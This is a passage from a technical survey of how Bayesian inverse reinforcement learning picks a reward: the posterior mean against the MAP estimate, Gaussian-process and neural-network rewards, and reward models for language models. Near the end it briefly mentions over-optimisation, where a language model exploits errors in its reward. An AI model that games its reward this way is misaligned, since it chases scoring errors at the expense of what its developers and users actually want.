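V^π(s) = Σ_s′ D_π(s, s′) r(s′),

where D_π(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ from s. D_π doesn't depend on r, so averaging over the posterior gives

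E[V^π(s)] = Σ_s′ D_π(s, s′) E[r(s′)],

the value of π under the mean reward. The expected loss, summed over states, is therefore a constant minus the summed value of π under the mean reward. The optimal policy for the mean reward has the highest value in every state at once, so no policy has a lower expected loss.

The argument holds for any transition function, so the posterior mean is still the right reward to plan with when the apprentice's transition function differs from the demonstrator's, as long as the reward is the same. There is no comparable result for the MAP estimate.

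Ramachandran and Amir claim the result for every norm of the vector of losses, but their proof only covers the sum. A counterexample for the L2 norm has two starting states, X and Y, with one choice in each, and two equally likely rewards. Under the first reward, option 1 is better by 1.1 in X and by 1 in Y. Under the second, option 2 is better by 1 in X and by 1.1 in Y. The best policy for the mean reward chooses option 1 in X and option 2 in Y. It loses 1 in one state and nothing in the other whichever reward is true, so the L2 norm of its loss is always 1. Choosing option 1 in both states loses nothing under the first reward, and 1 in X and 1.1 in Y under the second, so the expected L2 norm is 0.74. The sum is the more natural measure, though, and under it the mean reward's policy has the lower expected loss, 1 against 1.05.

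### The five-state chain

Choi and Kim object that the posterior mean averages over the whole space of rewards, including infinitely many that contradict the demonstrations. The optimal policy for the mean reward can therefore contradict the demonstrations too. The MAP estimate is the single most probable reward, so rewards elsewhere in the space don't shift it.

Their example has five states in a row and a discount factor of 0.9. Action a₁ moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, while a₂ always leads to the leftmost state, s₁. The true rewards are 0.1 in s₁, 1 in s₅ and 0 in between, so a₁ is optimal in every state. The observer sees optimal actions for all five states, knows that the three middle rewards are 0, and infers the rewards of s₁ and s₅ with a softmax likelihood. Both unknown rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and each has a Gaussian prior with variance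 1 centred on its true value.

The optimal policy for the posterior mean chooses a₂ in s₁, which contradicts the demonstrations. With a uniform prior, it also chooses a₂ in s₂. Choosing a₂ in s₁ keeps the agent there forever. If a move past either end of the chain leaves the agent in place, this lowers the value of s₁ from 2.14 to 1. The policy for the MAP reward matches the true policy under both priors.

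However, the bounds on the reward cause much of the posterior mean's error. Choi and Kim say that the prior mean is set to the true reward, but this holds only before the Gaussians are truncated at 0 and 1. Truncation moves their means to about 0.47 and 0.54 and leaves their peaks at 0.1 and 1. Action a₁ is best in s₁ only if the reward in s₁ is at most 0.26 times the reward in s₅. The truncated prior's mean is far outside this region, so the data would have to move the posterior mean into it, whereas the prior's peak is already inside, at the true reward.

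Whether the posterior mean fits the demonstrations also depends on the likelihood. Each condition for a policy to be optimal is a linear inequality in the reward, so if two rewards satisfy all of them, any average of the two does too. A posterior confined to rewards that fit the demonstrations therefore has a mean that fits them. In the chain, with a uniform prior and all inconsistent rewards ruled out, the mean would be (0.09, 0.67), and a₁ would be best in every state. The mean falls outside the set of consistent rewards only because the softmax model treats the observed actions as possible mistakes. An observer who is sure that the demonstrator makes no mistakes should use a larger β, which moves the mean back into that set.

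### The car race

The second comparison is a simulated car race with 3,150 states and 5 actions. The reward has five weights: one for reaching a goal, one for leaving the track, and three for zero, low and high speed on the track. Steering and braking work 90% of the time at low speed and 60% at high speed. Choi and Kim gave both methods the same softmax likelihood and the same Gaussian priors. Each prior had variance 1, and its mean was 1 for the goal weight and 0 for the others. Each of ten data sets contained five trajectories.

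For a slow, careful expert, both methods recovered weights that led to the expert's policy. The results for a fast expert differed:

| | Goal | Off track | Zero speed | Low speed | High speed | Steps to the goal | Steps at high speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 20.4 | 12.4 |
| MAP | 1.00 | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.29 | 24.8 | 16.0 |
| Posterior mean | 0.96 | −0.20 | −0.04 | −0.12 | 0.32 | 33.0 | 22.2 |

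Choi and Kim attribute the gap to the ratio of the speed weight to the goal weight, which is 0.33 for the mean and 0.29 for the MAP estimate. The true ratio is 0.10, so both estimates overvalue speed relative to the goal about threefold, and the cars spend extra time driving fast instead of finishing. The two estimates are about equally far from the true reward, at L2 distances of 0.33 and 0.30, but they lead to different behaviour because a small change in a weight can change the optimal policy a lot.

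As in the chain, the prior for the most important weight peaks at its true value, and the MAP estimate stays there. The mean also has sampling error because it averages random draws from the posterior. The MAP estimate produced better driving in this race, but the race compares these two ways of summarising a posterior on only one true reward.

### Fitting the demonstrations or limiting the loss

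Ramachandran and Amir's theorem concerns an average over all the rewards the demonstrator might have, whereas Choi and Kim check whether a policy agrees with a demonstrator whose reward they know. A policy can do well by one standard and badly by the other, so the chain is not a counterexample to the theorem. If the observer believes that the demonstrator makes mistakes and that the two unknown rewards could be anywhere between 0 and 1, then a₂ is the best choice in s₁ given those beliefs, but it turns out badly because the beliefs were poor.

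The theorem implies that the mean's policy does at least as well on average as the MAP policy when an experiment draws true rewards from the prior, generates behaviour from the assumed choice model and computes the mean exactly. Choi and Kim drew the true weights in their gridworlds from the prior, yet the MAP estimate lost less value than the mean. The cause must be sampling error in the mean, the mismatch between an optimal expert and the softmax likelihood, or chance over ten data sets.

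*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports returns under the true reward and averaged over the posterior, using 100 random 8 × 8 gridworlds with five short demonstrations each. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy under the true reward scores 100. That optimal policy averages only 64 over the rewards in the posterior. The policy for the posterior mean scores 75 under the true reward and averages 112 over the posterior, which is possible because the true reward sets the scale. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 states, and the optimal policy for the true reward crosses states that an observer has good reason to avoid.

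The MAP estimate can also be less useful than the posterior mean for choosing actions. When the agent picks option 1 in 6 of 10 choices and the prior is Laplace with b = 1, the MAP estimate is zero, so anyone using it to choose on the agent's behalf would be indifferent between the options. The posterior mean is 0.27, which correctly favours option 1.

The MAP estimate and the posterior mean can differ even with unlimited data. In the single choice among three options with true rewards 3, 1 and 0, behaviour determines the rewards only up to an additive constant. The Laplace MAP estimate is (2, 0, −1) for every scale b. The posterior mean under the same prior is (1.84, −0.16, −1.16) for b = 1 and approaches (1.67, −0.33, −1.33), the Gaussian estimate, as b grows. For an independent Gaussian prior with equal variances, the mean and the MAP estimate coincide with unlimited data, because the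 remaining uncertainty is symmetric around the reward with the smallest L2 norm.

### A peak that depends on the units

A probability density is an amount of probability per unit, so its peak can move when the units change. Let a reward weight w have a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose a program stores z = exp(w) instead, perhaps to keep the number positive. The density of z is

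p(z) = exp(−(log z)²/2) / (z√(2π)),

where the factor 1/z accounts for the stretching of the scale. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives log z = −1, so the peak is at z = 0.37. The peak of w is at 0, which corresponds to z = 1.

| Summary | Value for w | Value of z that this implies | Value computed for z directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 0 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Median | 0 | 1 | 1 |
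| Mean | 0 | 1 | 1.65 |

The posterior mean also changes when the reward is reparameterized, so this objection alone doesn't favour the mean over the MAP estimate. But the value of a policy is linear in the reward, which is a reason to average rewards rather than their exponentials or logarithms. There is no similar reason to compute the MAP estimate on a particular scale.

Defenders of the MAP estimate can answer that linear changes of units don't affect the inferred reward, because they scale the density by the same factor everywhere. For example, measuring a feature in minutes instead of hours changes its weight but describes the same reward, as long as the observer also converts the prior.

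IRL has an important change of variables that isn't linear, however. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe rewards through their optimal Q-values. The prior density of a table of Q-values is

p_Q(Q) = p_R(r) det(I − γP̄),

where r is the reward that gives these Q-values and P̄ contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the optimal policy. The determinant is constant while the optimal policy stays the same, and jumps when the policy changes. In the two-state world with γ = 0.5, it is 0.25 if the best policy is to stay put in both states, 0.5 if it is to go to B and stay there, and 0.75 if it is to switch states at every step.

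Suppose the posterior density over rewards has two peaks, one at a reward that makes staying put optimal and another, half as high, at a reward that makes constant switching optimal. The MAP reward is the first. If the same posterior is written as a density over Q-values, the second peak is one and a half times as high as the first, so the most probable table of Q-values corresponds to the second reward. Both densities describe the same beliefs and assign the same probability to any given set of rewards. Bajgar and colleagues found that leaving out the determinant that converts one density into the other made little difference to their samples, so the effect may often be small in practice.

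The peak of a distribution may also be far from most of its probability. For 36 weights with independent standard normal priors, the most probable weight vector is zero, but the most probable length of the vector is √35, or about 5.9. Almost no draws from the prior are close to zero, because the region around zero has very little volume.

### A single reward has no error bars

The MAP estimate doesn't indicate how far the true reward might be from it. Brown and Niekum (2017) give an example of the problem this can cause in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A robot sees one demonstration that avoids red squares and stays on white ones, which shows that red is worse than white but not how much worse. The maximum likelihood reward makes red only slightly worse, so the robot crosses red squares when it starts from a different place. A policy that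 guards against the worst plausible rewards goes around them.

Their remedy leaves room for the MAP estimate. They use it to choose a policy and then test that policy against the rest of the posterior:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each one, calculate how much value the chosen policy loses compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses and read off a high quantile, moving a little further up the list to allow for the limited number of draws.

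With 1,000 independent draws, the 961st smallest loss is an upper bound on the 95% quantile with 95% confidence. Successive draws from a Markov chain are positively correlated, so the same bound holds with somewhat lower confidence.

In 200 random 9 × 9 gridworlds, the true loss of MAP policies rarely exceeded the bounds, which were much tighter than a worst-case bound based on feature counts. For policies from Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, one demonstration gave an average bound of 0.94, and the true loss stayed below the bound in 98% of the trials. An earlier theoretical guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to give the same average bound.

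The bounds are reliable only if the likelihood describes the demonstrator well. They often underestimated the loss when the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and the observer assumed a consistency of 50. This answer to the objection also requires the full posterior, so it gives up the main practical advantage of the MAP estimate, which is that it needs little computation. Brown and Niekum also use a uniform prior on weights with an L1 norm of 1, so their MAP estimate has no Laplace or Gaussian penalty.

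### A penalty without a belief

An L1 or L2 penalty doesn't have to express anyone's beliefs, as *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* argued for regression. The ten choices give an example. For 8 of 10, the Laplace prior with b = 1 gives a MAP estimate of 0.85. Another observer might have no view about w but believe that the probability p of choosing option 1 has a density proportional to p²(1 − p)². This observer's posterior mean for w is

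(1/5 + 1/6 + … + 1/10) = 0.85.

We can't tell from the estimate alone which observer produced it. More data would distinguish the two, since for 10 of 10 their estimates are 2.20 and 1.60.

This counts against reading a prior into every penalty, but not against the penalty itself. Komanduru and Honorio use the L1 norm because it limits the harm from errors in the transition probabilities, a reason that involves no belief about rewards. Someone who uses a penalty for such a reason can't claim the rest of the Bayesian interpretation, such as a meaningful width for the corresponding posterior.

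### Methods that keep the whole posterior

An apprentice that minimises expected loss needs only the posterior mean reward. To avoid rare disasters or choose which demonstration to request next, it needs the full posterior, which is hard to compute. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that visits rewards in proportion to their posterior probability. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward, updates the optimal policy if necessary, and accepts or rejects the proposal according to the ratio of posterior densities.

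Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of states. They see this as no real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but rescaling changes the softmax likelihood unless β changes too. Their condition also bounds how much the log-likelihood can vary, regardless of the number of states, so the guarantee is of little use for large problems with informative data.

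*Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) replaces sampling with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. Its method, AVRIL, trains two neural networks together. One outputs a mean μ and a variance v for the reward at each step, and the other outputs a single table of Q-values. The objective favours a good fit to the demonstrated actions, penalises distance from the prior, and includes a term weighted by λ that keeps the two networks consistent.

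The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and its penalty at each step is

½(μ² + v − 1 − log v).

The μ² term is the L2 penalty from MAP estimation, and the other terms keep the variance from collapsing to zero. Chan and van der Schaar call the result a sparsity regulator, but a squared penalty doesn't produce exact zeros. On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilation and antibiotics with the highest accuracy of the methods they compared. They left out earlier Bayesian methods, including MAP estimation, because these must solve a planning problem repeatedly.

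AVRIL ties the reward to a single table of Q-values, even though many different tables could explain the behaviour, and this makes the reward look far more certain than it is. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also found the method very sensitive to λ. In a 3 × 3 gridworld, λ = 0.1 essentially returned the prior, while λ = 0.5 reduced the standard deviation to below 0.001 in eight of the nine states.

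Bajgar and colleagues returned to sampling with ValueWalk, which samples Q-values instead of rewards. Computing Q-values from a reward requires planning, but the Bellman equation gives the reward for a table of Q-values in one step. This calculation is also differentiable, so the sampler can use gradients to make long moves that are still likely to be accepted. With 144 states, ValueWalk took 0.77 seconds per effectively independent sample, compared with 246 seconds for PolicyWalk. With 9 states, the times were 0.20 and 0.86 seconds.

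In the 3 × 3 test of ValueWalk, the prior was an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and the demonstrations led to a final square with a reward of 10. Under the posterior, this reward could be positive or mildly negative. It could be negative only if other squares also had negative rewards, which the agent was escaping by heading for the exit. A MAP estimate would give one combination of these rewards and omit the other explanation. ValueWalk is still slow on larger tasks. Training on three standard control problems took 2 to 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

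Q-based variational IRL, or QVIRL, which comes from the same research group, tries to combine the two approaches. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values, including the correlations between them, and derives the distribution of rewards from the Bellman equation. The maximum in that equation isn't Gaussian even when the Q-values are, so QVIRL replaces it with a Gaussian of approximately the same mean and variance. In the 100 gridworlds, all three methods inferred one reward per state. The prior on each reward was an independent Gaussian with mean −1, and 5,000 samples per gridworld from ValueWalk served as the reference for the true posterior:

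| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Score of the policy for the mean reward | Score of the cautious policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 89% | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22.2 | 36.7 |

The cautious policy maximises the average return over the worst 10% of rewards in each method's posterior. AVRIL's intervals contained the true reward only about half the time, even though its λ had been tuned on separate gridworlds to match ValueWalk's samples. These tests come from work on a competing method, but *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports that a variational method's uncertainty estimates were unreliable for choosing new demonstrations. Using QVIRL's uncertainty estimates to choose demonstrations worked nearly as well as using ValueWalk's.

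AVRIL, ValueWalk and QVIRL all use Gaussian priors in these tests, so a MAP estimate under the same priors would have an L2 penalty. None of the three papers reports this estimate as a baseline, so their good results don't show that the full posterior beats it. Choi and Kim's experiments remain the most direct comparison among these works. Comparing the mean and the peak within AVRIL or QVIRL, the two variational methods, wouldn't help either, because both approximate the posterior over rewards with a Gaussian, whose mean and peak are the same point, even where the true posterior is skewed or has several peaks.

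## Gaussian process and neural network rewards

If every state has its own independent reward, the observer cannot infer the reward of a state the agent never reached, even if an almost identical state has a large reward. Modeling the reward as a function of state features lets the observer estimate it in such states. The L2 penalty has a natural counterpart for functions. Sparsity takes a different form, because a smooth reward is rarely zero in most states but may depend on only a few features.

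### Gaussian process priors

A Gaussian process is a prior over functions. It gives the rewards of any finite set of states a joint normal distribution, and a kernel k(x, x′) supplies the covariance between the rewards of two states with features x and x′. If the mean is zero and K is the matrix of these covariances, the penalty is

½ rᵀK⁻¹r.

Qiao and Beling's quadratic program has the same penalty but computes the covariances from the features with a kernel, so it also applies to states that the observer adds later.

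For three rooms in a row at positions 0, 1 and 2, the kernel exp(−½(x − x′)²) gives the rewards of neighbouring rooms a correlation of 0.61 and those of the two end rooms a correlation of 0.14.

| Rewards in the three rooms | Penalty, independent Gaussian with σ = 1 | Penalty, Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 1.16 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.5 | 6.96 |

The penalty is still quadratic, but it is now far larger for rewards that jump between neighbouring rooms than for rewards that don't. If the observer knows only that the first room has a reward of 1, the most probable rewards in the other two are 0.61 and 0.14, whereas the independent prior gives zero for both.

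A Gaussian prior on the weights of a linear reward is a special case of a Gaussian process prior on the reward. If r = Φw, where each row of Φ contains the features of one state and the weights are independent with variance σ², then the rewards have covariance K = σ²ΦΦᵀ.

### Learning which features matter

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combine a Gaussian process prior with the softmax agent that uses soft Q-values. Their method, GPIRL, also learns the kernel:

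k(x, x′) = v exp(−½ Σᵢ Λᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Here v is the overall variance of the reward and Λᵢ ≥ 0 is the relevance weight of feature i. If Λᵢ = 0, feature i has no effect on the reward, so two states that differ only in that feature must have the same reward, which need not be zero. If Λᵢ = 4, the rewards of two states that differ only by 1 in that feature have a correlation of 0.14, so they can be quite different.

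Levine and colleagues don't estimate every state's reward directly. They choose a smaller set of feature vectors, the inducing points, and proceed as follows:

1. Take the features of all states on the demonstrated paths as inducing points, and add some random states.
2. Propose rewards u at these points and values for v and Λ.
3. Fill in the reward of every state with the Gaussian process mean, r = K_ru K⁻¹u, where K_ru holds the covariances between the states and the inducing points.
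4. Compute the soft Q-values for r and the log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions.
5. Add the log-priors, and move u, v and Λ to increase the total until it stops rising.

The total is, up to a constant,

log P(D | r) − ½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K| − ½ tr(K⁻²) − Σᵢ log(1 + Λᵢ),

where K is now the covariance matrix of the inducing points. The result is a MAP estimate of the rewards and the kernel together, which explains the unfamiliar terms. With a fixed kernel, log|K| would be a constant. With a learned kernel, it creates a trap. A normal density centred on zero can be as high as one likes at zero if its variance is small enough, so setting u = 0 and shrinking v would push the total to infinity. Letting all the relevance weights go to zero has the same effect, because it makes the rewards perfectly correlated.

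The term −½ tr(K⁻²) keeps the objective from growing without bound as K approaches singularity. If λ is an eigenvalue of K, −½ log λ rises as λ approaches zero, but −1/(2λ²) falls much faster. Levine and colleagues also assume a little noise in the positions of the inducing points, which stops K from becoming singular as long as at least one feature is relevant.

The last term makes the relevance weights sparse. Its slope is 1 at Λᵢ = 0, so a feature stays off unless the slope of the other terms exceeds 1, just as a Laplace prior with b = 1 would require. But the slope is only 0.1 at Λᵢ = 9, so strongly relevant features escape most of the shrinkage that a Laplace prior would impose. (The corresponding density, 1/(1 + Λᵢ), has an infinite integral, so this prior is improper.)

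Learning the kernel makes optimization harder because the objective can have several peaks and inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inducing points. Levine and colleagues restart the search from random points to avoid poor peaks. GPIRL has no exact solution because the observer sees only actions. *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, a 2025 review, instead presents Gaussian process IRL as regression on noisy reward values, which would have an exact solution.

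### GPIRL against linear rewards

The first test world was a 32 × 32 grid scattered with coloured objects. The true reward was positive both within 3 squares of colour 1 and within 2 squares of colour 2, negative near colour 1 alone, and zero elsewhere. With two colours, the observer had 128 yes-or-no features, such as "within 3 squares of colour 1", most of which were irrelevant.

With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the policies from GPIRL did as well as policies from the true reward. This held as the number of colours rose to 12. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did worse. A Laplace prior on its weights improved the results, but they were still worse than GPIRL's.

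The reason is that the true reward depends on two features jointly. Let f₁ and f₂ indicate being near colours 1 and 2. Being near colour 1 alone is bad, so f₁ needs a negative weight. Being near colour 2 alone is neutral, so f₂ needs a weight of zero. The weighted sum is then negative near both colours, where the true reward is positive. A Laplace prior can discard irrelevant features, but it can't create the missing product f₁f₂. If that product were included, a linear reward with two nonzero weights would be exact. The observer would have to add all 8,128 pairwise products to be sure of including it, and Levine and colleagues did not test a Laplace prior on such a list.

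The other test used a simulated motorway. The driver goes as fast as possible, but does not exceed double the speed of traffic when within two car lengths of police. With yes-or-no features, GPIRL did only slightly better than the linear methods on the training road. It did much better on new roads, which suggests that the linear methods had fitted the behaviour with the wrong features. GPIRL also did best on human demonstrations. On the paper's supplementary page, Levine and colleagues list the three best methods for this task as GPIRL, maximum entropy IRL with a Laplace prior, and a method that builds its own features.

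Levine and colleagues acknowledge that these tests favour GPIRL, because they chose rewards that are hard to express linearly. They expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good linear features are available.

### Weight decay on a neural network

A neural network can also represent a nonlinear reward. One can then penalise the network's weights, the rewards it outputs, or an average of those rewards over visited states. All three penalties can be quadratic, but they imply different assumptions about the reward.

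Weight decay adds λ‖θ‖₂² to the loss, where θ contains all the network's weights. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior on each weight with variance 1/(2λ). If the network has a single linear layer, this is the same as the Gaussian prior on feature weights. Some training programs instead shrink the weights directly after each step of an adaptive optimiser, which doesn't correspond exactly to this prior.

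With two layers the effect can be quite different. Suppose the reward of option 1 in the ten-choice example is w = uv, the product of two network weights, each with a standard normal prior. The penalty is ½(u² + v²). For a given w, it is smallest when |u| = |v|, where it equals

|w|.

The Gaussian prior on the network's weights thus has the same effect as an L1 penalty on the reward with b = 1. For example, when option 1 is chosen 6 times out of 10, the estimated reward is exactly zero.

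This doesn't make the prior on w a Laplace prior, because the product of two independent standard normal variables has infinite density at zero. The most probable w is therefore always zero, whatever the agent does, and finding the most probable network weights gives a different answer from finding the most probable reward. Larger networks have many more ways to produce the same reward, so anyone using weight decay as a prior on rewards should check which rewards it favours.

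### Penalties on the rewards themselves

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, define the penalty directly on the reward of every state-action pair. They write it as a function ψ of the cost, which is the negative reward, and require only that ψ be convex in the costs, not in the weights of the network that produces them.

Let ρ_E(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the demonstrator visits a pair, and ρ_π(s, a) the same for a learner with policy π. These are their occupancies. Ho and Ermon prove that inferring a cost with penalty ψ and then training a learner on it gives the policy that minimises

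ψ\*(ρ_π − ρ_E) − H(π),

where H is the discounted entropy of the policy and ψ\* is the convex conjugate of ψ, defined by ψ\*(x) = max_c [x·c − ψ(c)]. For the penalties from MAP estimation it works out as follows:

| Penalty on the rewards | What the learner must do about the gaps in occupancy |
|---|---|
| None | Close them exactly |
| λ‖r‖₁ | Keep every gap within λ |
| λ‖r‖₂² | Pay 1/(4λ) times the sum of squared gaps |

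This is the same duality that Dudík and colleagues used, with each state-action pair as its own feature. Ho and Ermon point out that exact matching fails in large environments because a small set of demonstrations contains few of the possible pairs, and an exact match would prevent the learner from ever visiting the others.

*On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives uniqueness of the solution as one reason for using a strongly convex penalty on the cost parameters. According to the paper, this eliminates the ambiguity. However, the solution still depends on the penalty chosen.

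### Penalties averaged over visited states

Summing over every state-action pair is impractical in a large environment, so practical methods average over the pairs in the data. The penalty in Ho and Ermon's own algorithm is such an average. *Imitating Cost-Constrained Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes this penalty as a sum over the demonstrator's occupancy.

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use the same form with a squared reward,

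ψ(r) = α E_E[r(s, a)²],

where E_E is the average over the demonstrator's state-action pairs. Their method trains a single network for the soft Q-function and obtains the reward from the Bellman equation. They say that averaging over the demonstrator's pairs lets the penalty adjust to any expert.

But a prior is set before the agent's behaviour is observed, so it can't depend on that behaviour. In the ten-choice example, let option 1 have reward 0 and option 2 have reward −1. The average squared reward over the agent's choices is 0.2 if it picks option 1 eight times and 0 if it picks option 1 ten times, so the penalty on the same reward function changes with the agent's behaviour.

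The dependence also removes the penalty where it is most needed. If the agent never takes an action, its reward has no weight in the average and can fall to minus infinity, as it does under maximum likelihood. Consider a learner that still picks both options equally often, and maximise the average reward of the demonstrator minus that of the learner and minus the average squared reward. The best rewards for options 1 and 2 depend on how one takes the last average:

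| Squared reward averaged over | 8 of 10 for option 1 | 10 of 10 for option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both options equally | 0.30, −0.30 | 0.50, −0.50 |
| The demonstrator's choices | 0.19, −0.75 | 0.25, −∞ |
| Half the demonstrator's, half the learner's | 0.23, −0.43 | 0.33, −1 |

Garg and colleagues used the version in the last row for their continuous control tasks, as Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) explain in *LS-IQ*. They analyse what it does. With weight c on the penalty, and d_E and d_π for the frequencies of a pair under the demonstrator and the learner, the best reward is

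r(s, a) = (1/c) · (d_E − d_π)/(d_E + d_π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Completing the square shows that the method fits a reward of 1/c to the demonstrator's pairs and −1/c to the learner's. The constant c therefore sets the scale of the reward, much as R_max did in Ng and Russell's program.

This penalty depends on the learner's policy as well as the data. If the learner picks option 2 less often, a large negative reward for that option is penalized less, even though nothing about the demonstrator has changed. Al-Hafez and colleagues show that this makes the usual policy update inexact, because the learner can change the penalty by visiting different states. They trained an additional network to correct this, but it made little difference in practice.

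Two other changes mattered more. The first replaced the moving target for the demonstrator's Q-values with a fixed one, which improved performance considerably, though its justification is only intuitive. The second corrected the value of states where an episode ends. IQ-Learn sets that value to zero, which can make ending an episode too attractive when ordinary steps have negative rewards. In a toy task with a forbidden area that ends the episode, the IQ-Learn version failed to reach the goal consistently, while the corrected version succeeded.

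LS-IQ matched or outperformed the comparison methods on six simulated locomotion tasks with 1 to 25 demonstrations. These scores measure imitation, so they support the penalty as a way to stabilise training but provide little evidence about whether the inferred reward is right. Garg and colleagues report a high correlation between IQ-Learn's rewards and the true ones, but correlation does not depend on scale or additive constants. The squared penalty remains a reference point for later methods such as *RIZE* (2025), which proposes adaptive regularisation.

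Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also build a prior from the data. Their observer infers both the reward and the agent's own model of the world, P̂. The prior is proportional to

exp(λ Σ log P̂(s′ | s, a)),

summed over the transitions in the demonstrations. It favours agents who understand the world well, and places no penalty on the reward. In effect it is a second likelihood with an adjustable weight. It can still help. In a 5 × 5 gridworld with one goal, they converted the inferred rewards into probabilities with a softmax over squares. The goal received 0.21 with λ = 0.001 and 0.43 with λ = 0.5, against 0.36 for a method that learned the transitions first.

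### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use neural network rewards to train a model on human preferences. People see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to score responses so that the chosen ones score higher. The usual likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model,

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r⁺ − r⁻))),

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the two scores. This is the softmax choice model with two options and β = 1. Only the difference matters, so each prompt leaves its own additive constant undetermined.

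The constants became a problem for Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, who combined several reward models by taking, for example, their median or minimum score. If one model's scores for a prompt are all ten points lower than the others', the minimum always comes from that model. They added the penalty

η(r⁺ + r⁻)²

for each pair, with a small η, to pull the two scores towards opposite values. (They print it with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises. It needs a minus sign.)

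Unlike IQ-Learn's penalty, this one can be read as a prior. The sum r⁺ + r⁻ is the same whichever response the person prefers, so the penalty depends on the pairs the researchers showed and not on the person's answers. For a given set of pairs, it is a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2η) on each sum.

It covers only half of what an ordinary Gaussian prior would, however:

(r⁺)² + (r⁻)² = ½(r⁺ + r⁻)² + ½(r⁺ − r⁻)²

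Penalising the sum of the scores fixes their additive constant but doesn't limit their difference. With one comparison and a separate score for each response, the likelihood keeps rising as the difference increases, so the estimated difference grows without bound. Independent Gaussian priors with σ = 1 would limit it to 0.67, which gives a predicted probability of 66%. In a real reward model, shared network weights and limited training may also restrain the difference.

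Fixing the constants does not determine the scores of unfamiliar responses either. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, differing only in their random seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 largest models had similar accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a mean of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. The random seed helped determine the scores that the comparisons left open, as a prior does in Bayesian inference. Combining models reduced the resulting errors but did not remove those that all the models shared.

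### Bayesian inference of a language model's reward

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) applies Bayesian IRL to a language model to infer what its training has taught it to pursue. It pairs responses from a model trained to avoid toxic language with responses from the original model, and treats the trained model's response as preferred. The reward is linear in features from a fixed, pretrained encoder, with a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights and a Bradley–Terry likelihood. The MAP estimate would be L2-penalized logistic regression on feature differences.

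Bou and colleagues instead approximate the whole posterior, using an independent normal distribution for each weight. They add the data in rounds, with the posterior from each round serving as the prior for the next. They take a steady fall in the log-determinant of the covariance matrix as evidence that the reward is becoming less ambiguous.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Suppose the two responses in every comparison differ by the same amount on one feature as on another, so that the data determine only the sum of the two weights. With prior standard deviations of 1 and 100 comparisons that are each close to even, the true posterior standard deviation of each weight is about 0.71, and more comparisons like these would barely lower it. The best approximation with independent weights gives 0.20, which approaches zero with more data. Even the exact log-determinant would fall, because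 the sum becomes more certain while the difference stays as uncertain as it was under the prior. Features from a language model's encoder are likely to include many strongly correlated combinations.

Bou and colleagues also test the inferred reward by training the original model on its posterior mean. They report that this reduced toxicity about as much as training on the toxicity classifier used to produce the expert. This is good evidence that the reward is useful for that task, though different rewards could pass the same test. They also cite Bayesian reward models that Yang and colleagues trained in 2024 to limit over-optimisation, the tendency of a language model to exploit errors in its reward.

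In *X-KD*, Cai and Yuan (2026) use Bayesian IRL to train a small language model to imitate a larger one. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. They add the prior and consistency terms from Chan and van der Schaar's AVRIL to the imitation loss.

Most gains were small. The most general version beat its direct baseline by at most 0.19 points on summarisation, translation and school mathematics, and tied with it in one of the six comparisons. A simpler version gained more over a weaker baseline, raising mathematics accuracy from 9.2% to 10.5% for the smallest student. These comparisons add both terms at once, so they don't show how much the prior contributes. Cai and Yuan also found the results sensitive to the weight on the consistency term, as with AVRIL.

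## Choosing the prior and its strength

A Laplace or Gaussian prior needs a centre and a width, and the observer has to choose both. In Choi and Kim's gridworld experiment, the observer knew the distribution that had generated the true rewards, so the results show how much the best possible choice can help.

### What the right prior is worth

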